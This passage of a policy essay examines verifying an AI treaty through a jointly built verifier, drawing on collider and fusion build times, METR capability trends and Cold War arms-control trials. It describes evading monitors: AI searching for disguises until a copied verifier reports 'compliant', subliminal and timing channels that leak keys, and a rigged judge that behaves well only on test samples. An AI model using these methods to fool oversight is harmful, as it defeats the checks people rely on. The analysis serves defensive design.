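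States do build such substitutes. NASA has spent years finding other ways to reach the station and keep it in orbit, and Russia now wants its returning physicists to work on machines at home. The United States and China depend on each other for parts of the supply of chips and of minerals used in electronics, and both are trying to end that dependence. A verifier's designers should therefore expect any dependence to weaken over time, perhaps faster than they can renew the agreement.

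They would also have to choose a shared benefit that both states keep needing. Electricity works on a space station because the station needs it every minute and can't store enough for a year. A finished AI model would be a poor choice, since a state that has copied the weights no longer needs the partner who helped make them. Computing time or a steady supply of replacement chips would keep a state dependent for longer. But if one state needed these much less than the other, it could threaten to leave whenever the verifier was about to find against it.

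The exchange of crew seats may be easier to copy. Each state could station engineers at the other's declared data centres to maintain the verifier's equipment, and any repair could require people from both sides. Neither government would then need to fear that its rival was quietly neglecting the equipment or altering it. The engineers could also spy, so the host would want to limit where they went. If a government suddenly sent them home, its rival would know the same day and could use whatever time remained before a secret training run could finish to respond.

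## How long facilities take to build and how fast AI changes

A verifier that is finished too late will have nothing useful to check, even if its owners cooperate well. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's largest accelerator, took almost fourteen years from approval to first beam, and ITER expects to start research about twenty-eight years after its members signed the treaty, while the lead in AI changes every few weeks. The comparison is partly unfair because a verifier is much smaller than a collider and only some of its parts have to keep up with AI.

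### Three construction schedules

| | Approval | First operation | Time between | Planned end | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC | December 1994 | September 2008 (first beam) | Almost 14 years | Early 2040s, after an upgrade | Four years behind the faster of two original schedules |
| ITER | November 2006 (treaty signed) | 2034 (planned start of research) | About 28 years | 2042, unless the members extend the treaty | Full fusion fuel moved from 2035 to 2039 |
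| Space station | January 1998 (present agreement) | November 2000 (first resident crew) | Almost 3 years | 2030 | Almost seven years behind Reagan's 1984 deadline |

CERN's Council approved the LHC on 16 December 1994, and protons first circled the machine on 10 September 2008, according to CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider*. *LHC has been approved today* (Hrivnac, 1994), an e-mail sent to colleagues on the day of the approval, gives the two schedules in the Council's resolution. Under the first, CERN could start with two-thirds of the magnets in 2004 and reach full energy in 2008. Under the second, the whole machine would be ready in 2004 if non-member countries contributed as much as CERN expected. CERN's *Switching on the Large Hadron Collider* calls the two-stage plan largely impractical. Nine days after the first beam, a faulty electrical connection damaged the collider and stopped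 it for more than a year.

CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) long after the project began. *The LHC Timeline* (Maiani and Bonolis, 2017) starts in 1980, and by the time of approval CERN had already dug the tunnel for an earlier accelerator. Upgrades are slow too. The CERN Council approved a more intense version of the collider in 2016, and CERN expects to start it in 2030.

ITER was first due to produce a plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, in 2018. Construction began in 2010, and in 2016 the ITER Council moved the target to 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER delays revision of project's timeline*. A 2024 plan dropped this step, which ITER's Director-General, Pietro Barabaschi, called "really rather symbolic", according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. ITER will instead begin research in 2034 with a more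 complete machine, at an extra cost of €5 billion. The Council endorsed the overall approach in November 2024, according to ITER (2024).

ITER's planned start has moved from 2025 to 2034, but the two dates mark different events. The old plan began with a brief test at 100 kiloamperes, and the new one begins with operation at 15 megaamperes, a current 150 times as large, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*. Two later milestones give a better measure of the delay. According to slides by Becoulet, an ITER official, full magnetic energy has slipped from 2033 to 2036, and the first use of deuterium and tritium, the fuel for a real fusion reactor, from 2035 to 2039. Physics World also gives 2039. The ITER treaty has an initial term of 35 years and will expire in 2042, three years after that, unless the members extend it.

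Much of the work on the space station came before the 1998 agreement, so the three-year figure understates how long it took. Reagan had asked in January 1984 for a station within a decade, and the hull of Russia's Zvezda module was left over from a Soviet station that never flew. Engineers could also save time on a verifier by adapting existing equipment, but one state would then have to trust something the other had built alone.

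A verifier doesn't need a 27-kilometre ring like the Large Hadron Collider's, so there is no reason to expect it to take fourteen years to build. The causes of ITER's delays are more relevant than their length. Becoulet lists late deliveries, quality problems, difficulties with the regulator, Covid and unrealistic plans. A verifier made from two states' components could easily suffer from late deliveries and quality problems too. Its regulators would in effect be two rival security services, each with good reasons to be hard to satisfy.

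### Chips and models

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, announced in 2024 that it would release a new generation every year instead of about every two. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to *Data Insights*, a series from the research institute Epoch AI. If sales kept growing at that rate, about five-sixths of all the AI computing power ever sold would, at any time, have been sold in the previous two years. A verifier whose sensors fitted only the chips on sale when its design began could miss most of the computing it was supposed to monitor.

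Models turn over even faster. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index and records which model has the highest score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about 15 times in two years.

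Some of those changes were tiny. Epoch counts any increase in the score as a new lead, and says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. A change of leader may also matter little to a verifier if the new model works much like the old one. But a company can have newer models it hasn't released. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October 2026. If all three training runs had exceeded the treaty's limit, Anthropic would have had to declare them all within about four months. An inspection as long as METR's would also have lasted longer than the typical lead.

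METR also estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. The estimate covers one company and uses that company's own version of Epoch's index, so it may not hold for other companies.

### How METR measures task length

Changes of leader show how often models are replaced. To measure how much they improve, METR uses the length of the tasks they can do. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and the model itself usually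 finishes much sooner.

METR's time horizon has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set METR used until the autumn of 2026. That set had begun to run short of tasks hard enough to measure the best models.

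METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The models are strongest on tasks that a computer can mark automatically, and they did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

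AI could also help a state evade the verifier. If the two states design it together, both will have the design, and each can build a copy at home. Each could then have an AI model try thousands of ways to disguise a training run until the copy returns a verdict of "compliant".

### A verifier that takes two years

Suppose that two states need two years to agree on a verifier and build it, which would be quicker than any of the three facilities. If the length of task that the best AI model can do, measured by the time a person would need, doubles every four months, it doubles six times in that period, a 64-fold increase. A starting length of one hour would grow to 64 hours, or about eight working days. A starting length of 16 hours would grow to 1,024 hours, or about half a year of full-time work.

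Small changes in the assumed doubling time make a large difference. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A doubling time 10 per cent longer than four months reduces the factor of 64 to 44, and one 10 per cent shorter raises it to about 100. If the doubling time were eight months, the factor would be only 8. There is good reason not to extend the trend over the LHC's construction period, because a four-month doubling time would then give 41 doublings and a factor of about two trillion.

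A model does not become 64 times as capable when its time horizon grows 64 times. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

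The writer Ramez Naam also disputes that the trend describes real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from inside OpenAI to argue that the length of the company's real research tasks that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. If he is right, designers of a verifier have more time than the factor of 64 suggests. This would reassure them less about evasion, because a state practising against a copy of the verifier gets a clear score, which real research lacks.

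Tests of dangerous abilities would probably be the first part of the verifier to go out of date. A test that separates safe models from dangerous ones when the talks begin may pass every model, or fail every model, by the time the verifier starts work. METR released its first set of tasks in March 2025, a larger one in January 2026 and the longer tasks in November, so it has needed new material about every ten months. When it enlarged the set in January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models and found that most results stayed within the earlier margins of error. This shows that tests can be revised without starting again, although METR didn't need a rival government's permission to revise its own.

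The AI model that reads the logs would also age, and after two years it would be examining code written by much newer systems. Even if the states could replace it overnight, they would probably choose a published model that both can examine, and Epoch finds that the best of these are six to seven months behind the leading closed models in skills relevant to cyberattack and defence. The treaty's threshold would also need revision, because a limit expressed in arithmetic operations would permit more and more over time. In one year the raw computing power available for AI grew 2.6 times, but by Epoch's estimate its capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) grew 4.6 times. Sensors attached to particular chips would have to be replaced whenever the chips were.

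Much of the rest would last. A power meter measures watts whatever program is running, and a seal on a cabinet still works after the computers inside are replaced. Digital fingerprints are short codes calculated from a file that show whether anyone has altered it, and the method for comparing them does not depend on how capable the AI model is. The same is true of the split keys that stop either state from acting alone, the rule that the machine reports only a verdict, and most of the treaty text on access and disputes.

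AI changes faster than large facilities can be built, which suggests giving the verifier a durable core with replaceable tests and sensors. But both states would have to approve every replacement. Suppose they renew the tests once a year and take six months to examine each new version. The tests in use would then be between six and eighteen months old. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow almost threefold between the start of a review and the tests coming into service, and about 23-fold by the time those tests were replaced. Faster construction wouldn't solve this. The states would have to review updates faster or write tests difficult enough to remain useful for several years.

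### Inspection rules from 1997

The 1997 protocols for inspecting chemical weapons still largely work because the weapons haven't fundamentally changed, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), which uses an Uppsala University database. The paper puts AI's cycles at 6 to 24 months and concludes that inspection protocols for AI would need continuous revision.

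Their database covers 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It records who inspects and how, so it supports their advice on designing an inspectorate better than their estimate of how fast AI changes. They don't show how they derived that estimate. States inspect each other directly in 95 per cent of the bilateral cases. Multilateral treaties use inspectors from an institution in 47.4 per cent of cases, about ten times the bilateral rate. These institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often.

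When technology changes fast, a permanent institution has the advantage that it can keep engineers working on the next version while the current one is in service. Without such an institution, two governments might have to reopen negotiations for each version. Keeping those engineers would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give salaries of $80,000 to $130,000 for nuclear and chemical inspectors, compared with perhaps $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at the leading AI companies. They also note that the chemical weapons inspectorate loses experience because it limits its staff to seven years.

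Treaty members revise lists slowly even in the stable case. After a Novichok nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add that family of chemicals to the treaty's schedules. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. It consisted of a few new entries, but it took longer than the longest AI cycle in the Uppsala analysis.

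### A warhead detector built from an Apple IIe

Defenders of a joint verifier can reasonably reply that the machine doing the checking need not be as advanced as the thing it checks. For some purposes, a very old machine may be better.

The best example comes from nuclear disarmament. An inspector can measure a warhead's radiation to confirm that it is genuine, while an information barrier hides the full measurement, which would reveal the weapon's design. The host must be sure that the barrier leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that the host hasn't rigged it. Alexander Glaser, a Princeton physicist, said in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

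After about thirty years of work on radiation-measurement devices for verifying the dismantlement of nuclear weapons, nobody had produced one that both sides would accept. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, blamed distrust of the electronics. Earlier prototypes used complicated processors, proprietary parts or commercial operating systems, and one ran a version of Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser built theirs around an Apple IIe home computer, whose 6502 processor was designed in the 1970s.

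The 6502 processor was chosen for its simplicity and its age. It has only 4,237 transistors, where a modern processor has billions, so it has little room for a hidden function and little power to run one. Enthusiasts have also photographed the chip and reconstructed its whole circuit. It was made for home computers forty years ago, so its makers could hardly have planted a flaw to defeat a warhead inspection that nobody had yet designed.

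The device works by comparison. The inspector first records the gamma radiation of a trusted reference warhead, perhaps one chosen at random from a missile, to make a template. To check another object, the device counts 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them by energy into 256 channels and merges these into 12 broad bands. It then calculates how far the 12 totals differ from the template:

χ² = Σ (M<sub>i</sub> − T<sub>i</sub>)² / T<sub>i</sub>

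M<sub>i</sub> is the object's count in band i, and T<sub>i</sub> is the template's. If the template has 400 in a band and the object gives 440, that band adds 40² / 400 = 4. The device adds up all 12 bands and passes the object if the total is below a set limit. Kütt and Glaser arbitrarily chose a limit of 100 for the prototype. In a real inspection, the two states would have to negotiate the limit, because a low one would reject some genuine warheads and a high one would accept some fakes.

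Kütt and Glaser tested the device on laboratory sources instead of warheads. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the genuine warhead, and the same source with a little radioactive caesium added stood in for the false one. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of results were clearly separate. At the count rates they expect in real inspections, one measurement would take two or three minutes. The program is about 4,000 bytes long, so a patient inspector could read all of it.

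The prototype still used a modern high-voltage module, and the template would itself be a secret that somebody had to store safely. Kütt and Glaser also needed a way to prove that the chip in the machine was a genuine 6502. They suggested x-raying it to compare it with the known circuit, or confirming its age. A factory still makes 6502s, but a new one would lack the protection of having been made before anyone had a motive to tamper with it.

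### Where old hardware is too slow

An AI verifier could use a processor like this for its final step. A 6502 can compare two fingerprints, check that both states have turned their keys and light a green or red lamp. Both governments need to believe the lamp more than any other part, so there is a good case for controlling it with a chip that anyone can understand.

A 6502 processor is too slow to check a large AI model. A warhead's radiation reduces to 12 numbers, but a model can have a trillion weights, which would fill two million megabytes at two bytes each. Even at an optimistic 100,000 bytes a second, a 6502 would need more than seven months just to read them once. A faster computer would therefore have to produce the fingerprint, and a state could rig that computer instead.

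It is harder still to rerun part of a declared training run and check whether it gives the declared result. A modern AI chip performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second. A 6502 can do at most about half a million simple additions a second, so it would need more than sixty years to repeat one second of the AI chip's work. Different chips also round numbers differently, and the small discrepancies can build up, so a checker may want the same model of chip that the prover used. That chip would be recent, complicated and quite possibly designed in one of the two rival countries.

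A compromise is to use AI chips that are a few years old. They could repeat a small sample of the work at a tolerable speed, and their makers would have had less reason to plan for a treaty that didn't yet exist. But unlike the 6502, an AI chip from 2020 has tens of billions of transistors, far too many for anyone to check by eye. Intelligence agencies were also already interested in such chips by then.

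Two years also looks short for developing the parts that both states must trust. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades preparing methods to monitor a nuclear test ban, and after three decades warhead inspectors still had no accepted information barrier. Most of that time did not go into building anything large. Kütt and Glaser want information barriers to be ready before the next chance for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, and the same approach would suit AI. If engineers from both countries had already tested the verifier's slow-changing core, governments would have to wait only for current tests and sensors once they reached an agreement.

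## Trials of verification equipment designed by adversaries

American and Soviet engineers faced much the same task decades before anyone proposed checking AI. They needed instruments that would sit on one state's territory, report to the other, and reveal only the fact that a treaty required them to check. Their record is a better guide to a jointly built verifier than CERN's or ITER's, because their instruments had to protect secrets from the start. They generally found good ways to measure things, but had much more trouble trusting a machine that the other side had built or handled.

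### A Soviet sensor in an American silo

In 1978, the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count American Minuteman long-range missiles without finding out where they were, according to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998). Gustavus Simmons was a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The plan, which the press called the missile shell game, was to shuffle 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos. Observers couldn't tell whether the trucks that moved the missiles were loaded, so a Soviet surprise attack would have had to destroy all 1,000 silos, according to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson.

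The Soviets would have wanted proof that the 1,000 American silos held only 100 missiles. Each silo was to contain a sealed unit that detected whether a missile was present. According to *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (Schmeh, 2018), the unit would include self-destruct mechanisms and a cryptographic module built by the Soviets. The Soviets would query all 1,000 units and count the replies of "missile", but only the Americans would know which serial number belonged to which silo.

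The Americans controlled the silos and the line to Moscow, so they could have changed "missile" to "no missile" on the way. To prevent this, each unit would attach a digital signature, a number calculated from the message and a secret key. The Soviets could check the signature, but the Americans couldn't forge it. The Americans wanted to be sure that the unit sent only one bit, a yes or no, so they would not forward a message they couldn't read.

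Simmons and his colleagues had already faced this problem with seismic sensors for a nuclear test ban. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a scheme that lets the host country read the sensor's messages but not forge them. The sensor adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit reading and encrypts all 64 bits with a secret key. The host gets a different key that can only decrypt, so it can read every message before passing it on. The receiver decrypts the message and accepts it only if it ends in 16 zeros, so a forger who guesses at random has a 1 in 65,536 chance of success on each attempt.

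### How to hide ten bits in a signature

Simmons saw that a host could read every message and still miss hidden information. Suppose that two different encrypted versions decrypt to the same reading. The host decrypts whichever one arrives, sees the expected reading and sends the message on. The receiver also notes which version the sensor used, and so learns one extra bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. In his original scheme, hidden bits reduced the protection against forgery. A sensor that hid 2 bits would leave only 14 of the 16 bits for that protection, raising a forger's chance of success to one in 16,384. Detecting the hidden bits could be as hard for the host as breaking the cipher.

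Later signature methods left more room, because they allow many valid signatures for the same message. One is the Digital Signature Algorithm, an American standard from the 1990s. The signer picks a random number k and calculates the first half of the signature:

r = (g<sup>k</sup> mod p) mod q

Here p, q and g are public numbers, and "mod" means the remainder after division. With the toy values p = 23, q = 11 and g = 4, r is 4 if the signer picks k = 1 and 5 if it picks k = 2. Either choice can lead to a valid signature. If the sensor and its owner have agreed that an even r means 0 and an odd r means 1, the sensor can send either bit through its choice of k. The host sees a valid signature and can't prove that the sensor chose k on purpose.

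To hide ten bits, the sensor keeps trying new values of k until ten agreed binary digits of r match the secret. Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues point out in *The Newton Channel* that each additional bit doubles the work, so ten bits need about a thousand tries. Even a modest computer could manage that.

Ten yes-or-no choices can distinguish 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possibilities, just enough to give each of 1,000 silos its own number. If every unit that reported a missile had also secretly transmitted its silo's number, Moscow would have had 100 targets instead of 1,000.

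Simmons's own history suggests that the danger in 1978 was smaller than this. He recalls that the first subliminal channels could carry only a couple of bits, and that later ones could carry a couple of hundred. With two bits, Moscow could have learned which quarter of the field a missile was in, leaving 250 possible silos. But Anderson and colleagues argue that a sensor could have revealed its location a few bits at a time. Five messages with two hidden bits each would have been enough if the Soviets could tell that all five came from the same sensor.

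The rest of the story is less certain. Schmeh could not work out how the original attack functioned, partly because Simmons wrote his account about twenty years later and no longer understood all of his own notes. One of Schmeh's readers doubts that the arms treaty of the time limited Minuteman missiles in the way described, and Schmeh suspects that Simmons confused them with the MX missile. The National Security Agency reportedly thought the attack would work in theory but would be easy to prevent. These doubts about the history do not affect the arithmetic, which holds for any field of 1,000 silos.

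The United States never used the plan. Simmons attributes this to its cost, not to the flaw. Later treaties used a simpler method. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the two governments declared the number, type and location of the weapons covered by the limits, then checked each other's declarations with satellites and with visits that mostly involved simple measurements. So each side eventually told the other where its missiles were, the information the shell game had been designed to hide.

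### Trusting a box that the other side built

One remedy for a subliminal channel is to leave the sensor no choice in what it sends. *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends a signature method in which a given message and key can produce only one valid signature, so that no k is left to manipulate. An AI verifier would need the same constraint on everything it sends out. If it could deliver its verdict at any millisecond within a period of about one second, it could hide ten bits in the timing, even if the verdict itself was a plain "compliant". Ten bits are too few to steal a model, but Anderson and colleagues note that such a channel can leak cryptographic keys, and 26 verdicts would be enough for a 256-bit key. A careful design would therefore release verdicts at fixed times and in a fixed format, with no written explanation.

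The textbook chapter describes several precautions that Sandia's engineers took with the seismic sensors for a test ban. They put the seismometers in a steel tube, lowered it into a drill hole and filled the hole with concrete, so the seismometers would record the vibrations if anyone tried to dig them out. The device also generated its signing keys inside the package after both sides had sealed it. Otherwise a state could have disowned an embarrassing reading by claiming that an official who knew the key had defected and forged it.

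If one side built the device, the other would still suspect it of containing hidden functions. Several proposals dealt with this with a method called cut and choose, in which one side makes a batch of identical devices and the other picks some to take apart. Suppose the second side dismantles nine of ten devices, chosen at random, and installs the tenth. A single rigged device then has a one-in-ten chance of being installed. If the builder has rigged two or more, the inspectors are certain to open at least one rigged device. They must also be able to recognise a hidden function, which is far easier in a seismometer than in a modern AI chip.

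Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, proposed a more general solution. Each party adds its own authentication to the data, so it needs to trust only the part it contributed. Everyone can still read the data, but nobody can forge a reading undetected unless all the parties conspire. An outside arbiter can also confirm that the data are authentic. Simmons regarded this scheme, developed at Sandia over nearly two decades, as a complete technical solution.

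It is complete only if, as he assumes, a working sensor exists and cheats can interfere only with the data. For AI, two independent signatures on a log of chip activity would show that nobody had altered the log since the sensor produced it, but not that the sensor was connected to the right chips or that the prover had declared all its chips.

### Two explosions and a network of seismometers

Nuclear tests gave the superpowers a chance to try out instruments together. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but each government had to use distant seismometers to estimate the size of the other's tests. The rock beneath the American and Soviet test sites carries shock waves differently, so the estimates were open to dispute. Some American officials believed the Soviet Union had exceeded the limit, and the United States had not ratified the treaty.

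The United States wanted to measure Soviet nuclear tests with a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads through the rock, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. The Soviets preferred seismology. In the Joint Verification Experiment, the two countries tried both methods on one explosion at the Nevada Test Site on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan on 14 September. A cable that close to a bomb might also pick up electrical signals that reveal something about the bomb's design, so the two sides had to agree on equipment to block them.

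The governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October, so the Americans never measured a Soviet explosion under the new rules.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* cites the experiment as an inspiration for AI verification. Amodo is an engineering firm that develops verification equipment, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the comparison is reasonable. Two hostile governments let each other's technicians work beside a live nuclear device, and a stalled treaty came into force two years later. However, they had agreed on the limit 14 years before the experiment, both sides knew when and where each explosion would happen, and neither host was trying to falsify the measurements. A similar trial for AI could establish whether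 a sensor measures a declared training run correctly, but somebody would have to try to cheat the sensor before anyone could rely on it.

The Group of Scientific Experts took on the harder task of detecting explosions that nobody had announced. The disarmament conference in Geneva set it up in 1976, and it included seismologists from both sides of the Cold War. In its first worldwide trial, in 1984, the participating countries exchanged basic measurements, such as the arrival times of seismic waves. They added full recordings in a second trial in 1991. A third trial, with a prototype of the international data centre, began in January 1995 while diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996.

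The treaty has not entered into force, so nobody can carry out the on-site inspections it provides for. But its monitoring network of about 300 stations is already operating, and Baker found no known major failure in its record. This is encouraging for AI because it means states can build and run a monitoring system before they are all bound by the rule it is supposed to check.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) reports that Sandia put an unattended seismic station into the field in less than 18 months in the late 1970s, so the equipment was not what took two decades. Much of the uncertainty was about how to interpret the signals. One theory predicted that explosions would be stronger than comparable earthquakes at high frequencies, which would have made small secret tests easier to detect. Sandia checked this by comparing an explosion and an earthquake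 about 20 kilometres apart, both recorded by a station 180 kilometres away. Above 20 vibrations a second, only the earthquake was stronger than the background noise, the opposite of what the theory predicted.

Sandia couldn't explain the result and advised caution. If negotiators had relied on the theory, they might have paid for a network that missed the tests it was meant to find. People now make plausible claims about AI too, such as that a training run has a recognisable pattern of power use. Engineers should test these claims just as thoroughly before a treaty depends on them.

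The seismologists' instruments mostly recorded earthquakes, which contained no military secrets, so countries could share the data freely. Logs from a data centre are much more sensitive. The seismologists' group also worked for twenty years within an established system of arms control, which is why Daley calls it an imperfect model. He suggests that an AI counterpart should work in short cycles and might begin with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. He also wants a panel with security clearances to handle the most sensitive results, so that the researchers don't publish instructions for evading the system.

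### An American X-ray machine at a Soviet missile plant

CargoScan is a different case because one side designed it alone. The 1987 missile treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the longer-range SS-25, whose first stage looked much the same from outside. The Soviet Union assembled the SS-25 at Votkinsk, where American inspectors lived beside the plant and checked what left it. A closed canister could have hidden a banned missile, so the inspectors used CargoScan, a large X-ray machine that imaged part of the missile inside.

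The United States alone developed the machine, according to a correction from the Center for Humane Technology, though enthusiasts sometimes describe it as a joint product. The Center published the correction because Tim Fist, a technology policy researcher, had described it that way in a podcast the Center produced about verifying AI agreements. Sandia National Laboratories also built a prototype of the whole inspection portal at its own test facility before the Americans installed the real one in the Soviet Union.

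In March 1990 the Soviets shipped several missiles from Votkinsk without letting the Americans scan them, and the two governments had to settle how the inspectors would operate the machine. Scanning then became routine, and inspections under the treaty continued until 2001.

CargoScan may therefore be evidence that rivals don't always have to design an instrument together, but it is no evidence that they can. The Soviet Union accepted a machine from its main enemy because the machine had one narrow job, stood at the plant gate and produced an image of limited detail while Soviet staff were present. A meter on the power line into a data centre might be acceptable on similar terms. But a verifier that reads training logs, code and model weights has to work inside the data centre, and the Soviets would never have allowed CargoScan inside the plant.

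### Plutonium behind an information barrier

In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA announced the Trilateral Initiative. After the Cold War, both countries had plutonium they no longer wanted for weapons, and they considered letting the IAEA confirm that it would never be used in weapons again. Some of this plutonium was still in weapon parts, whose shape and composition were secret. The agency's inspectors came from many countries, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help others build a bomb, so the two countries had to hide these secrets from the inspectors as well as from each other.

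According to Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, who ran the agency's office for the project, the participants considered four levels of ambition:

1. The agency would accept only material that was no longer secret.
2. It would accept secret forms of plutonium or enriched uranium, without trying to prove that they came from warheads.
3. It would confirm that an object was a warhead, or a part of one, of a particular model.
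4. It would begin at the missile and follow the warhead from the moment of its removal.

They chose the second level. The first would have required no new system. The third raised much greater security concerns. It would also have needed a template for each type of warhead, as Kütt and Glaser's prototype later did, and the agency would have had to make sure each template was genuine.

The engineers first looked for a measurement that could not pick up any secrets, but found none. So they decided to let the instruments measure everything they needed and to put an information barrier between the instruments and the inspector. The equipment would check three things: whether the container held plutonium, whether it had at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, and whether the total mass was above an agreed minimum. Both countries' weapons met the ten-to-one condition. A gamma-ray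 detector could check the first two conditions, and a neutron counter would help calculate the mass.

The inspector would see only "pass" or "fail", not the exact composition of the plutonium. A container holding 94 per cent plutonium-239 and 6 per cent plutonium-240 would pass, because the ratio is about 16 to 1. Plutonium from spent reactor fuel might contain 60 per cent plutonium-239 and 24 per cent plutonium-240, a ratio of 2.5 to 1, and it would fail.

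They also had to decide how many containers to measure. The working group never formally adopted a standard, but it treated the diversion of about 1 per cent of the stock as possibly significant. In a hypothetical stock of 10,000 containers, that would mean 100 fakes. An inspector who measured 300 containers chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake.

By November 2001 the two countries were close to agreeing on a model treaty text and had essentially settled the arrangements for storage sites at Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in South Carolina. In its final report in 2002, the working group found "no technical problem" that would prevent the agency from doing the job. But the new administrations of George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin were less interested in the project, and a separate 2000 agreement on disposing of plutonium had also drawn attention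 away from it. In a later conference summary, Shea wrote that the two governments decided to "call it a success, and walk away".

The agency never carried out the inspections. Engineers kept developing the equipment and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. Shea and Rockwood write in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the draft agreement could still serve as a basis for new agreements.

Politics was probably not the only obstacle. Shea had led the agency's side of the project, and the finding of "no technical problem" did not settle how each state could trust the finished machine. The host wants to examine the equipment last and keep it afterwards, because its memory may contain secrets. The inspector also wants to examine it last, in case the host has rigged it, and only one of them can.

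Testing the machine beforehand gives limited assurance, because an inspector can check it only on samples that aren't secret, and these may differ greatly from the material in the containers. A hidden function could detect the difference, measure the samples correctly and then pass every container that arrived later. An AI judge would have the same weakness if engineers tested it only on harmless training runs and then gave it real ones.

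### Britain and Norway swap roles

The United Kingdom and Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, began to work on the same problems in 2007. Interest in disarmament was growing, and four senior American political figures called for a world without nuclear weapons in a newspaper article that year (Persbo and Bjørningstad, 2008). The collaboration was a rare attempt by a nuclear state and a non-nuclear one to develop inspection methods together.

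In June 2009, Britain and Norway rehearsed the dismantling of an imaginary nuclear bomb in Norway. They swapped roles, with the Norwegians playing a nuclear-armed state and the British playing inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source took the place of plutonium. This arrangement meant that nobody could leak a real secret, and it gave the British the experience of being refused entry to a room. In a second exercise, in Britain in 2010, the Norwegians were the inspectors.

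The two countries also developed a prototype information barrier whose design both fully understood. This addressed the suspicion that one partner had added something extra to the plans, but an inspector still could not tell whether the machine matched those plans after a night in the host's storeroom.

Britain and Norway are allies in NATO, and neither expected the other to sabotage the equipment, so their exercise is weak evidence about rivals. But its method would be easy to copy. American and Chinese engineers could train a small, harmless model on a few hundred ordinary chips. One team would try to hide an extra training run while the other tried to find it, and then they would swap roles. Neither government would have to reveal anything about its real data centres.

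### Plutonium and training runs

Some practices from these trials would suit an AI verifier. The Trilateral Initiative's working group picked three physical facts that an instrument could check, rather than trying to establish whether Russia was disarming sincerely. A verifier of declared training runs could likewise check whether the total number of arithmetic operations was below the limit, or whether the finished model matched a digital fingerprint in the declaration. Limiting the answer to yes or no also makes sense, as long as the engineers control its timing and format as strictly as its content. They can test both the checks and the restricted output before any treaty exists.

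Baker, who later co-wrote the RAND working paper on verifying AI agreements, concluded in a 2023 study that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI chips would be no worse than those that states handled in nuclear arms control. The strongest nuclear verification systems all developed out of weaker ones. The superpowers, for instance, allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. He therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI and closing its gaps later.

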